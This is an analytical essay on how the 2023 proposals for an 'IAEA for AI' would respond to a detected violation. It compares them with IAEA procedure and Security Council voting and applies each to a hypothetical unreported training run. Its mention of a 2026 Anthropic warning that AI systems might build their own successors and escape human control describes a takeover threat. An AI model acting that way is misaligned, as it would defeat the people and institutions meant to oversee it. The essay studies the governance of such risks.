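# What the 2023 calls for an "IAEA for AI" said about detected violations

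## How the IAEA handles a violation, and what an AI agency would have to settle

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international agency that would oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees civilian nuclear activities. IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into bombs. When the agency finds that a state has broken the rules, it reports the state, and governments decide what to do next. Those who proposed a similar agency for AI in 2023 generally described the inspections, but they differed a good deal in how much they wrote about what should follow a failed one.

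The best-known call came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea within weeks, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists similar calls from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, the campaign group PauseAI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. The IAEA model appealed partly because of the size of the danger, since OpenAI's founders named nuclear energy as an earlier technology that carried a possible existential risk. It also appealed because most states accept the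 agency's inspections, which Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), called the most radical intrusion on national sovereignty yet devised. AI development also seemed measurable, since training a large model takes a great deal of computing power and electricity, and OpenAI suggested that an agency could track both. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the search for a single institution as having faded.

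### Article XII.C, step by step

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, deals with violations in a single paragraph, Article XII.C. Inspectors verify a state's accounts of its nuclear material and determine whether the state is keeping its agreement with the agency. They must report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and must pass the report to the Board of Governors.

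The Board, which consists of 35 member governments, must call on the state to "remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred" and report the noncompliance to all members of the agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not correct the noncompliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance that the agency or one of its members is giving, and may ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, may also suspend the state's membership rights, but only if the state has "persistently violated" its obligations. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority of those voting.

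The paragraph makes every step up to and including the report to the United Nations mandatory ("shall") and every penalty after that optional ("may").

Even the compulsory half of the procedure leaves governments more discretion than it appears to. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA department responsible for inspections, divided the procedure into five steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He put a formal finding by the Board between receiving the report and demanding a remedy. The Board need not make that finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. Once it has made the finding, it must tell the Security Council, but the Statute sets no deadline. In Iran's most recent case, the Board found noncompliance in June 2025 and voted to report it fifteen months later, in September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune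 (2026). Russia and China voted against but could not block the decision, because the Board decides such matters by simple majority and no member has a veto.

Governments have also never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, called this surprising and counted six states that the agency had reported since 1991. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, concluded that no case up to then had followed the straightforward process set out in the Statute. Findlay did not want a tighter definition, however, arguing that no wording could settle ambiguous cases. Findlay preferred that the staff report the facts and that the Board, which is made up of governments, take responsibility for calling them "noncompliance". The staff had moved in that direction in 2003, when they stopped considering themselves obliged to use the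 term in every case.

The rules for a state that refuses inspection are outside the Statute. Most states accept inspection under agreements that follow a template the IAEA issued in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand that a state take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while the state is disputing the matter elsewhere. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council when the agency "is not able to verify" that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, so nobody has to prove that the state built or even planned a bomb. According to Carlson, who worked from a record of the negotiations, the drafters chose this wording because they expected proof to be rare. On Carlson's reading, a state that obstructs its inspectors has committed a serious breach whether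 or not it was hiding anything. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. After that the finding stands, since the template excludes it from arbitration.

The agency can withdraw help on its own, but nothing in these documents lets it fine a state, close a plant, impose a trade embargo or force its way into a building. Its power to withdraw help comes from a plan that its founders never carried out. In the 1950s they expected the IAEA to hold nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful projects, which is why Article XII.C refers to the "recipient State". Findlay's chapter for Microsoft recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union began supplying other countries directly instead. A state that receives little from the agency therefore has little to lose when the agency cuts it off. An AI agency that inspected data centres and supplied nothing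 would have even less to withdraw.

### What the Security Council may do

Only the Security Council, whose powers and voting rules are set out in the United Nations Charter, can impose heavier penalties. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against. An abstention does not count as a veto, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, so a permanent member can let through a resolution it dislikes by abstaining.

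A country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which concerns peaceful settlement. The Charter has no such rule for Chapter VII, which provides for sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. If it considers those inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) reminded the IAEA Board of that duty after the Council had reimposed six resolutions on Iran.

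A report from the IAEA does not trigger any of this by itself. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat exists, but no rule requires its members to treat a broken inspection agreement as one, or to vote by a particular date. Even if they do find a threat, they can choose only to make a recommendation. The Board can also report a state without seeking action against it. Goldschmidt notes that it reported Libya in 2004 "for information purposes only".

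The General Assembly receives the same report. It may discuss the violation and recommend a response, but it must refer any question that calls for action to the Security Council. While the Council is dealing with a matter, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" tends to blur the distinction between monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means finding out whether parties keep the rules, through reports, audits or inspections. Enforcement means penalising a party that has broken them, or stopping the forbidden activity. The IAEA does a great deal of monitoring and very little enforcement. Findlay gives the reason in the chapter for Microsoft: "There is no standing international police force." International organisations can monitor states and, in extreme cases, ask the Security Council to act.

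Monitoring can serve as a kind of enforcement if the prospect of getting caught deters governments. The 1972 template lists deterrence "by the risk of early detection" among the aims of inspection. But that risk deters a government only if it expects detection to have bad consequences, even if they are no more than a rival's reaction or a lost trade deal. A proposal that relies on deterrence therefore still needs to explain where those consequences would come from.

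### Five questions and a test case

The IAEA's procedure provides five questions to ask about any proposal for an AI agency: (1) who detects a violation, (2) who declares it a violation, (3) who is told, (4) what follows, and (5) what happens if the state refuses to cooperate.

For AI, the first question could have several answers, including international inspectors, national regulators and the companies themselves. The second is largely a choice between experts and governments, and then of voting rules, since a board that needs unanimity gives every member a veto. The third matters because the IAEA template keeps most of what inspectors learn confidential, and AI companies would surely want at least as much protection for their designs. The fourth and fifth need separate answers because a penalty such as losing assistance works on a state that wants something from the agency, but a state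 that has locked out the inspectors may have decided it wants nothing.

A hypothetical violation makes the answers easier to compare. Suppose states have agreed on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which anyone training an AI model must notify the agency in advance. Inspectors learn, perhaps from electricity records, that a company in State A has trained a model above the threshold without notice. They ask to see the data centre and the model, and State A refuses. State A is a permanent member of the Security Council in version one but not in version two.

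The test case assumes that a violation has already been detected so that we can look at what happens next, although in practice detection could be the hardest part. As Findlay points out, uranium has to be mined and processed in a chain of industrial plants before it is dangerous, while AI is far more malleable and many more kinds of people could misuse it.

Rules copied from the IAEA would partly deal with version two. The Board could demand urgent access, conclude that the agency was unable to verify what had happened, and report State A by majority vote. State A would lose any assistance it was getting. Sanctions would then require nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. The rules would also have to specify whether "remedy forthwith" meant deleting the model, opening it to testing or merely declaring it late. A state can hand back nuclear material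 or place it under inspection, but a trained model is a set of files, which the company may have copied before anyone asked about it.

Another difficulty is that a private company did the training in the test case, while IAEA agreements bind states. The agency has historically dealt with governments and avoided close ties with the nuclear industry. Under IAEA-style rules, the easiest violation to charge would therefore be State A's refusal.

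In version one the Board could make the same finding, and State A could then veto any measure under Chapter VII. The nuclear system offers almost no guidance on this, because it mostly avoids the situation. The five permanent members are also the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises as nuclear powers. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, they accept inspection only at facilities that they have volunteered and that the agency has then selected. None of the 182 states that had comprehensive agreements as of May 2023 is a permanent member. An AI agency would have to inspect permanent members, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Its inspectors would therefore spend much of their time in version one, which the IAEA's designers could largely ignore.

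### How to establish that a text is silent

Some of the 2023 texts do not answer the fourth and fifth questions. Confirming that an answer is missing takes more care than quoting one. It requires reading the full text, rather than a news report about it, and searching it for "Security Council", "sanction", "penalty", "enforce" and "violation".

The term search and the reading are both needed. Of the five search terms, only "Security Council" appears in the articles of the IAEA Statute, so a search alone might suggest that the treaty has no penalties. The Statute instead uses "non-compliance", "corrective action" and "suspend", which only a reader would catch. A match can also mislead, for instance when "enforce" appears in a sentence about national law.

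OpenAI's post of May 2023 contains none of the five terms. It describes an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but does not mention what would happen if a company or government ignored that authority. This omission does not show that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever opposed penalties, because their post is short and they offered it as "initial thinking". The same omission would matter more in a long academic design meant to describe how an agency should work.

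## Proposals that described inspection but no penalty

OpenAI's post would let the proposed authority inspect, audit, test and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The restrictions could cover security as well as deployment. The list ends with "etc.", so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not mean it to be complete. They also exempted smaller models from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which suggests that the largest projects would need a licence. A body that grants licences can normally withdraw them, but they did not explain who would grant licences or how a developer might lose one.

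On paper, OpenAI's authority could limit the release of a product, whereas the IAEA cannot close a plant. But the IAEA's Board must report violations to the United Nations, and the post mentions nobody to whom the AI authority would report them. An order restricting deployment works if the developer obeys it or a government enforces it, and the post leaves out what happens otherwise.

The post's proposed sequence partly explains why it describes no penalty. Companies would go first, by voluntarily adopting "elements of what such an agency might one day require". Individual countries could then do the same, and the world would "eventually" need an international agency. During the voluntary stage, a company that changed its mind would break only its own promise. Countries that made the rules law could enforce them through courts and fines, but those penalties would fall on companies, and only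 in those countries. An international agency is needed mainly for countries that have not passed the law or do not apply it, and the post proposes no way to deal with them.

"Governance of superintelligence" also did not specify who would decide that somebody had broken the rules. It proposed that the agency focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries, which would reduce the number of possible violations. For decisions about the most powerful systems, it called for "strong public oversight", with people around the world setting the limits democratically, but OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design this process. Such a process would be poorly suited to deciding whether one data centre had exceeded a threshold.

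Near its end, "Governance of superintelligence" gave one reason for building the technology at all: stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail because the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and the number of builders is growing. This does not contradict the call for an agency, since stopping everyone is harder than restraining a few very large projects, but it does make enforcement look harder. If costs keep falling, more developers will be able to cross a given capability threshold each year, and the data centres they need will be less conspicuous.

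### Licences at home, standards abroad

Altman had readily discussed penalties six days before the post appeared, at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day, Altman first proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and "can take that license away". Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that companies would behave better if an agency could put them out of business, and Altman replied that an agency should clearly have that power.

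Altman preferred to decide which models would need a licence by what they could do, such as helping to create new biological agents, though counting the computing power used in training would be the easiest test. The licensing scheme was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, did not think a new agency was necessary.

This is a fairly complete domestic penalty. The agency withdraws the licence, and if the company continues anyway, it faces enforcement by the US government.

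Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no control over AI arriving from abroad, and asked how anyone could give an international authority the power to regulate fairly. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had called for an international agency the month before, answered that this was "probably over my pay grade". Altman then offered the IAEA as a precedent, while granting that the idea sounded naive. He thought it was workable because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and "the power the US has over these companies", which would allow the United States to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

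The IAEA's member governments decide by vote, whereas Altman was describing one government that controlled the supplies everyone else needed. Later in the hearing, he told Graham that "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some set of standards and controls had global effect. Cutting off a country's chips would probably be a heavier penalty than any the IAEA can impose by itself. But Altman presented the supply chain as a reason other countries might accept American standards, and did not say what the United States should do to a country that accepted the standards and then broke them.

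Altman's written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is milder. It recommends US licensing or registration with "incentives for full compliance", and asks policymakers to consider how to apply licensing "on a global scale", perhaps with intergovernmental oversight. A global licence could in principle be withdrawn worldwide, but Altman did not propose this. The "enforcement actions" mentioned in the statement are those OpenAI takes against users who break its usage policies.

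Press coverage blurred the difference between the national and the international proposal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), in an Associated Press report, wrote that Altman had proposed "a U.S. or global agency" with the authority to take licences away. In the transcript, Kennedy asks for advice to Congress, and Altman's answer refers only to "a new agency". Readers who relied on the news report would wrongly think that this answer proposed an international penalty.

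### What "backing power" could mean

OpenAI's post suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or "we could collectively agree", with "the backing power of a new organization", to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The post did not explain what that power would consist of.

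Inspection without penalties might provide only information. Developers could keep to a shared limit if each could see that the others were doing so, and an agency that measured everyone's progress would make this visible. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational for each state only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained as well. However, Wagman does not think information would be enough and calls for "enforceable brakes".

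Another possibility is legal cover. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, which generally restricts such agreements. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An organisation with official standing could make the agreement lawful, which would protect the companies that joined but do nothing about a company that stayed out or cheated.

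If the agency issued licences, "backing power" could mean refusing permission for the next large training run until enough time had passed. A company that trained anyway would be committing an obvious violation, but somebody would still have to stop it.

The reading that would put the most pressure on a violator is control of supplies, which is close to what Altman had described to Durbin. Governments could withhold advanced chips from a violator, or restrict trade more widely. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Salib proposes the threat as a way to reach an agreement, but a similar threat could help keep one in force. The new organisation would then depend on one of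 its members, the United States, for its power to enforce the agreement.

Whichever reading is right, a cap on capability growth would be harder to police than a compute threshold. A developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but measures the model's capability by testing it afterwards. The model would already exist by the time inspectors could show that the developer had exceeded the yearly rate. The developer could also dispute which tests counted, much as governments have disputed what counts as noncompliance at the IAEA.

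States might not be parties to the agreement. The passage is about coordination "among the leading development efforts", so "we" may refer to the companies. An agreement between companies would be something like a contract, and a court would handle any breach.

### Marcus and Reuel leave the model open

Marcus and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist on 18 April 2023, a month before the hearing. The article called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, academics and the public.

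The proposed agency would mostly do research and give advice. It would develop tools for auditing chatbots, for example to find out whether ChatGPT was biased when an employer asked it to judge a job applicant. It would measure how much misinformation was circulating and how much of it came from AI. It would also keep experts on call to advise on new developments, such as software that let amateurs chain several unreliable AI systems together. At the Senate hearing, Marcus compared the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does research rather than inspections.

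Penalties come up twice in the article, but neither case involves a state that has broken an international rule. Marcus and Reuel suggested that the agency could ask how the large-scale spreading of misinformation "might be penalised", which left the question to an institution that did not yet exist. They also cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a sign of poor global coordination. The ban restricted the deployment of an AI system, as OpenAI's proposed authority was meant to do, but Italy imposed it without an international agency.

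Marcus and Reuel then offered two models. One was the IAEA, an agency "with inspection rights" whose Statute had been approved unanimously by 81 countries. The other was the International Civil Aviation Organisation, a UN agency that advises countries while they make their own laws. They called this second model "softer", with "less focus on enforcement". They did not choose between the two, writing that finding the right model would take time.

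The comparison overstates the IAEA's role as an enforcer, so a reader who preferred that model for its enforcement would be disappointed.

Marcus and Reuel also cited Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as believing the time for such an agency had come. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* reports a weaker statement from Pichai, that there should eventually be global guidelines for AI, which can exist without an agency or penalties.

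The missing penalty matters less here than in OpenAI's post, because Marcus and Reuel proposed no threshold or ban, so a government could hardly have violated their plan. Marcus was open to strong powers, at least within the United States. At the hearing, he recommended a monitoring agency with "authority to call things back" after their release.

### What company leaders have said since

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing on competition with China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that it was important for American AI not to be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and two other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, a notable shift since 2023. Because the industry was resisting new rules at home, it had little reason to work out penalties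 for breaking international ones.

The mood changed again in 2026. In June, Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might soon build their own successors and escape human control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company urged its rivals and partners to help build a "multilateral regime of AI arms control". In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing the pace of AI progress, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

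The plan becomes less specific as it extends beyond the company. In the first step, AI developers give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, without forgetting how hard it is to check that everyone complies. In summarizing this last step, Amodei mentions the problem of detecting violations but doesn't say how to respond to them.

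Another part of the argument does imply a consequence for violations, though. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If that is right, the United States would have to speed up again as soon as China broke an agreement. The threat is believable because carrying it out requires no UN vote and is in America's interest anyway. But it is an unfortunate penalty, since it would bring back the race that the agreement was supposed to slow.

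In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote welcomes a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline partly answers the question of who is told. The export controls disadvantage China, but they are already in place and would do so whether or not China kept an agreement. They would work as a penalty only if the United States offered to relax them in return for compliance and then tightened them again after a violation.

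Amodei's essay is mostly about American legislation. He set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and supported three bills known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Altman took a similar approach in his Senate testimony three years earlier. Both executives proposed a definite consequence for companies that broke domestic rules, and both relied mainly on American control of chips to restrain other countries.

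The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to an earlier policy essay by Amodei, credits him with accepting that governments should be able to restrain dangerous systems, but finds the weakness in "the international half of the proposal". Its first recommendation is a UN General Assembly process on how to verify what frontier developers are doing. This would bring in more countries but would not supply a penalty, because the Assembly can only make recommendations.

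### Whether the omission matters

There is a good case for leaving penalties out of an early proposal. In the spring of 2023 there was no treaty on advanced AI to violate. OpenAI's founders were writing about systems that did not exist, and thought the risks of existing ones were comparable to those of other internet technologies. People can also agree on aims long before they agree on penalties. Marcus and Reuel cited a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which 91 percent of 13,000 respondents across 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. Trade sanctions against the respondents' own countries would probably not get that much support. The governments of the United States and China, whose participation matters most, might well stay away from talks that began with how to punish them.

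Companies also had particular reasons not to propose penalties. How states should punish one another is a question for governments, and any sanctions an American company proposed would have been aimed partly at its foreign competitors.

The IAEA's own history weakens this defence. Its founders included a paragraph on noncompliance in the Statute before the agency had carried out any inspections, although they left the later steps optional and vague. A rule about violations has to exist before the first violation to influence behaviour, so the lack of a treaty in 2023 is a reason to keep the rule short and flexible rather than omit it.

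Postponing the question of penalties may also make inspections harder to design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) has a section headed "Enforcement shapes verification". If the penalty for an illegal training run is the loss of future chip supplies, inspectors mainly need to know who has chips and how they use them. If the penalty is deletion of the model, inspectors also have to find every copy, which means searching many more computers. Governments can hardly decide how much inspection to accept until they know which penalty it would support.

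Wagman's argument about confidence is also a reason to include penalties. A government gives something up when it restrains its own companies, and it does so expecting that its rivals will have to do the same. A treaty without penalties might be easier to sign, but each signatory would have less reason to comply.

Karpf makes the harshest criticism, although it concerns monitoring inside companies rather than between states. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs this with the threat of enormous fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects the company to capture its monitors, and pay is one way this could happen. Evaluators who have the same skills as the Anthropic engineers beside them, but earn a fifth as much, will sooner or later apply for jobs at Anthropic.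 If they earn the same as the engineers, the money is likely to come from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named as an example.

The argument that monitoring needs penalties is stronger at the international level, where no government stands above the parties. Still, monitoring can sometimes work without heavy penalties. The IAEA cannot fine anyone, yet it has had to report very few of the states it inspects. But most of those states never tried to build a bomb, so the rules were easy for them to follow. The leading AI developers are all trying to build what the rules would restrict, and their governments want them to succeed. The nuclear record is therefore only weak evidence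 that inspection alone would be enough for AI.

On balance, the omission was reasonable in an opinion article that proposed no binding rules. It is harder to defend in OpenAI's post, which proposed an authority with the power to restrict deployment but did not consider that a government might refuse. Also in 2023, an academic paper by Lewis Ho and co-authors, some of them at AI companies, discussed enforcement and left it to states, and an essay by Mustafa Suleyman and Ian Bremmer went further. By late 2026, the fact that the proposals without penalties were first thoughts no longer did much to excuse the omission.

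### The unreported training run

In the test case, electricity records reveal the training run in State A, much as OpenAI's founders would have expected. State A then refuses the inspection, and their plan describes no penalty for refusing.

The authority could still order the company not to deploy the model. The company might comply in public but use the model privately for its own research, and nobody outside could check this while State A kept the inspectors away. If the company released the model openly with State A's approval, the proposal gives the authority no further step to take. This would be true whether or not State A was a permanent member of the Security Council, because the plan has no step that a veto could block. Another government could bring the matter to the Council, but it would be relying on the UN Charter rather than OpenAI's proposal.

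The effect of the measures Altman described to the Senate depends on which country State A is. A small country that imports all its advanced chips would be vulnerable, since the United States could cut off its supply. China would also suffer, but less. In both cases, the company would keep its existing model, and the penalty would affect only the next one. If State A is the United States, the scheme fails, because the government that is supposed to withdraw the licence is protecting the company and also controls the chips.

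Under Marcus and Reuel's proposal, what happens to State A depends on whether the agency follows the civil aviation model or the IAEA's, which they left open. A civil aviation-style agency would offer State A advice, and the training run might have been legal under State A's own laws. An agency modelled on the IAEA could report State A to the United Nations, where any action would face the same risk of a veto as under the IAEA's own rules.

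Amodei's plan has a better chance of catching the violation early, at least if the company had accepted embedded evaluators, who might have reported the run before anyone checked the electricity records. The response would depend on which country State A was. If it were China, the United States could call the hotline, keep its export controls and stop slowing down its own companies. If it were the United States, China could also call the hotline and speed up, but it would have no comparable hold over American chip supplies.

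## Academic designs that left enforcement to states

Two research papers went into much more institutional detail than OpenAI's post or the article in The Economist. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) surveyed the jobs that international bodies might do and sorted them into four possible institutions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) designed a single institution and described what would happen to a state that fell short of its standards. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers. The July group also included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the August group included Anka Reuel and two people from Microsoft. Reuel's April article with Marcus had not chosen between the IAEA and civil aviation as a model, but the August paper chose aviation, along with shipping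 and finance.

Neither paper's design gives the agency itself the power to punish a state. Most of the consequences the papers describe would come from other governments refusing to trade, though only Trager and colleagues explain how a violation would lead to that refusal.

### Four institutions, one of which might inspect

Two of the institutions Ho and colleagues describe would mainly handle technology. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and share it with countries that cannot build their own. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to models.

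The Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ho and colleagues suggest that it too should aim to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". It would have no compliance role because it would issue no rules. It could still help with enforcement indirectly, since governments are unlikely to agree on how to punish a large training run if they disagree about whether it is dangerous. But Ho and colleagues doubt that it could produce agreement about the danger if states nominated the experts, because AI risk, unlike climate change, has no established research field to shield those experts from political pressure.

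The remaining institution, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to an "IAEA for AI". It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The least intrusive monitoring Ho and colleagues describe is self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more intrusive option is for the organisation to review whether each country has adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The most intrusive is for the organisation to detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues compare this to the IAEA's inspections.

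They do not recommend a point on this scale. They attribute the idea of inspecting data centres to "some observers" and warn that governments will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring. In a footnote, they expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", although they think the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers.

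### What "enforcement" covers

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions might perform, and put four of them under the heading "International rulemaking and enforcement". These are setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. Despite the heading, the four functions include little enforcement. Ho and colleagues define monitoring compliance as conducting audits and evaluations and issuing certifications or licences. An audit can reveal a violation, but it does not penalise the violator. Licensing is closer to enforcement, but they do not say whether the institution could withdraw a licence or what would happen to a developer that continued without one.

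Ho and colleagues present controlling inputs as a way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and make monitoring easier, though it could also hurt a violator, since a country without chips cannot train large models. Their existing example is the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to stop the sale of certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those governments acted without an international AI agency and were not responding to a breach of any AI agreement.

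The paper does not mention the Security Council or include any sanction for a state that breaks the rules. Apart from the heading, "enforce" appears in a passage about existing agencies checking how well countries enforce their own regulations, and in one where membership of the Collaborative rewards countries for joining a regime that "enforces responsibility". Neither passage describes a response to a violation.

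In their summary of the organisation's main difficulties, Ho and colleagues list persuading states to take part, keeping up with changing risks and choosing which AI systems to cover, but not dealing with a participant that cheats. Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), has the same emphasis. In it, Ho asks how countries "will be incentivised to adopt its standards or accept its monitoring", but not what should happen if they adopt the standards and then break them.

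Ho and colleagues were surveying possible functions rather than drafting a treaty. They call their list non-exhaustive and do not argue that their four institutions are the best arrangement. Still, their eight functions are specific enough to separate "distribute and enable access" from "develop frontier AI", and they could easily have added a ninth for responding to violations.

### Incentives that could become penalties

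Ho and colleagues describe most of the pressure they would put on states in a passage on "incentivizing participation". They hope that agreement about the risks, together with financial and technical help, will persuade many governments to take part. They also suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation. Countries could refuse to import AI from places the organisation had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries that fall short of aviation standards.

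The same measure can reward states for joining or penalize them for cheating. A government that joins to buy chips has a reason to follow the rules if it expects to lose access to chips for breaking them. This works only if somebody decides that a member no longer qualifies and suppliers act on that decision. Ho and colleagues cover neither step, so their incentives mostly affect states that have not yet joined.

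Unlike the IAEA, which has little to withhold, the Collaborative could have stopped supplying advanced AI to a violator. Cutting off access would be easy if members used the models remotely but nearly impossible if they had downloaded them. Ho and colleagues also point out that the most useful systems to share would be among the most dangerous to spread. And the countries best able to train an illegal frontier model would have the least need for the Collaborative's models.

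The paper treats cheating as a reason governments might not join. In the "more distant case" of high-stakes agreements on AI development by states, such as arms control treaties, Ho and colleagues expect some governments to stay out from "fear of clandestine non-compliance" by others. Governments may also worry that inspectors will pass their secrets to adversaries. To address these fears, the paper suggests tracking computing resources, automating the monitoring of large training runs and setting security rules for inspectors. Ho and colleagues admit that negotiations over verification are always fraught, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and often fail, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

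These remedies would help a government learn that a rival was cheating, but they would be less useful to one that expected to find out and be unable to do anything about it.

### Certifying states rather than companies

Trager and colleagues considered only civilian AI, which excludes anything a government develops under its own direct control for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. One reason was that companies were doing most of the frontier work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Another reason was that arms control tends to be slow and often fails, whereas existing international rules for civilian industries offered a model that governments might accept sooner.

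The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum safety standards and judge whether each country's regulators met them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would certify countries rather than individual companies. To qualify, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

As an example, Trager and colleagues sketch a standard that would require countries to issue three kinds of licence:

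- **Models:** A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10²⁴ operations, and would have to give the national regulator its plans in advance.
- **Companies:** Firms that train models using more than a set amount of computation would have to show, among other things, that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
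- **Data centres:** Operators with more than, say, 1,000 high-end chips would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report any customer training a frontier model.

National authorities would penalise a data centre that broke these rules and could revoke its licence. Legislators would also create new forms of liability for harm. These domestic penalties are about as concrete as the ones Altman had described to the Senate.

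Trager and colleagues wanted to keep international inspectors away from the leading companies because an inspector with enough access to establish that a frontier model is safe may learn how to build one, and could take that knowledge to a rival country. National regulators would act as a "firewall", giving the IAIO evidence of how they regulate without revealing a company's methods. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, but the home country would still have to impose any penalty.

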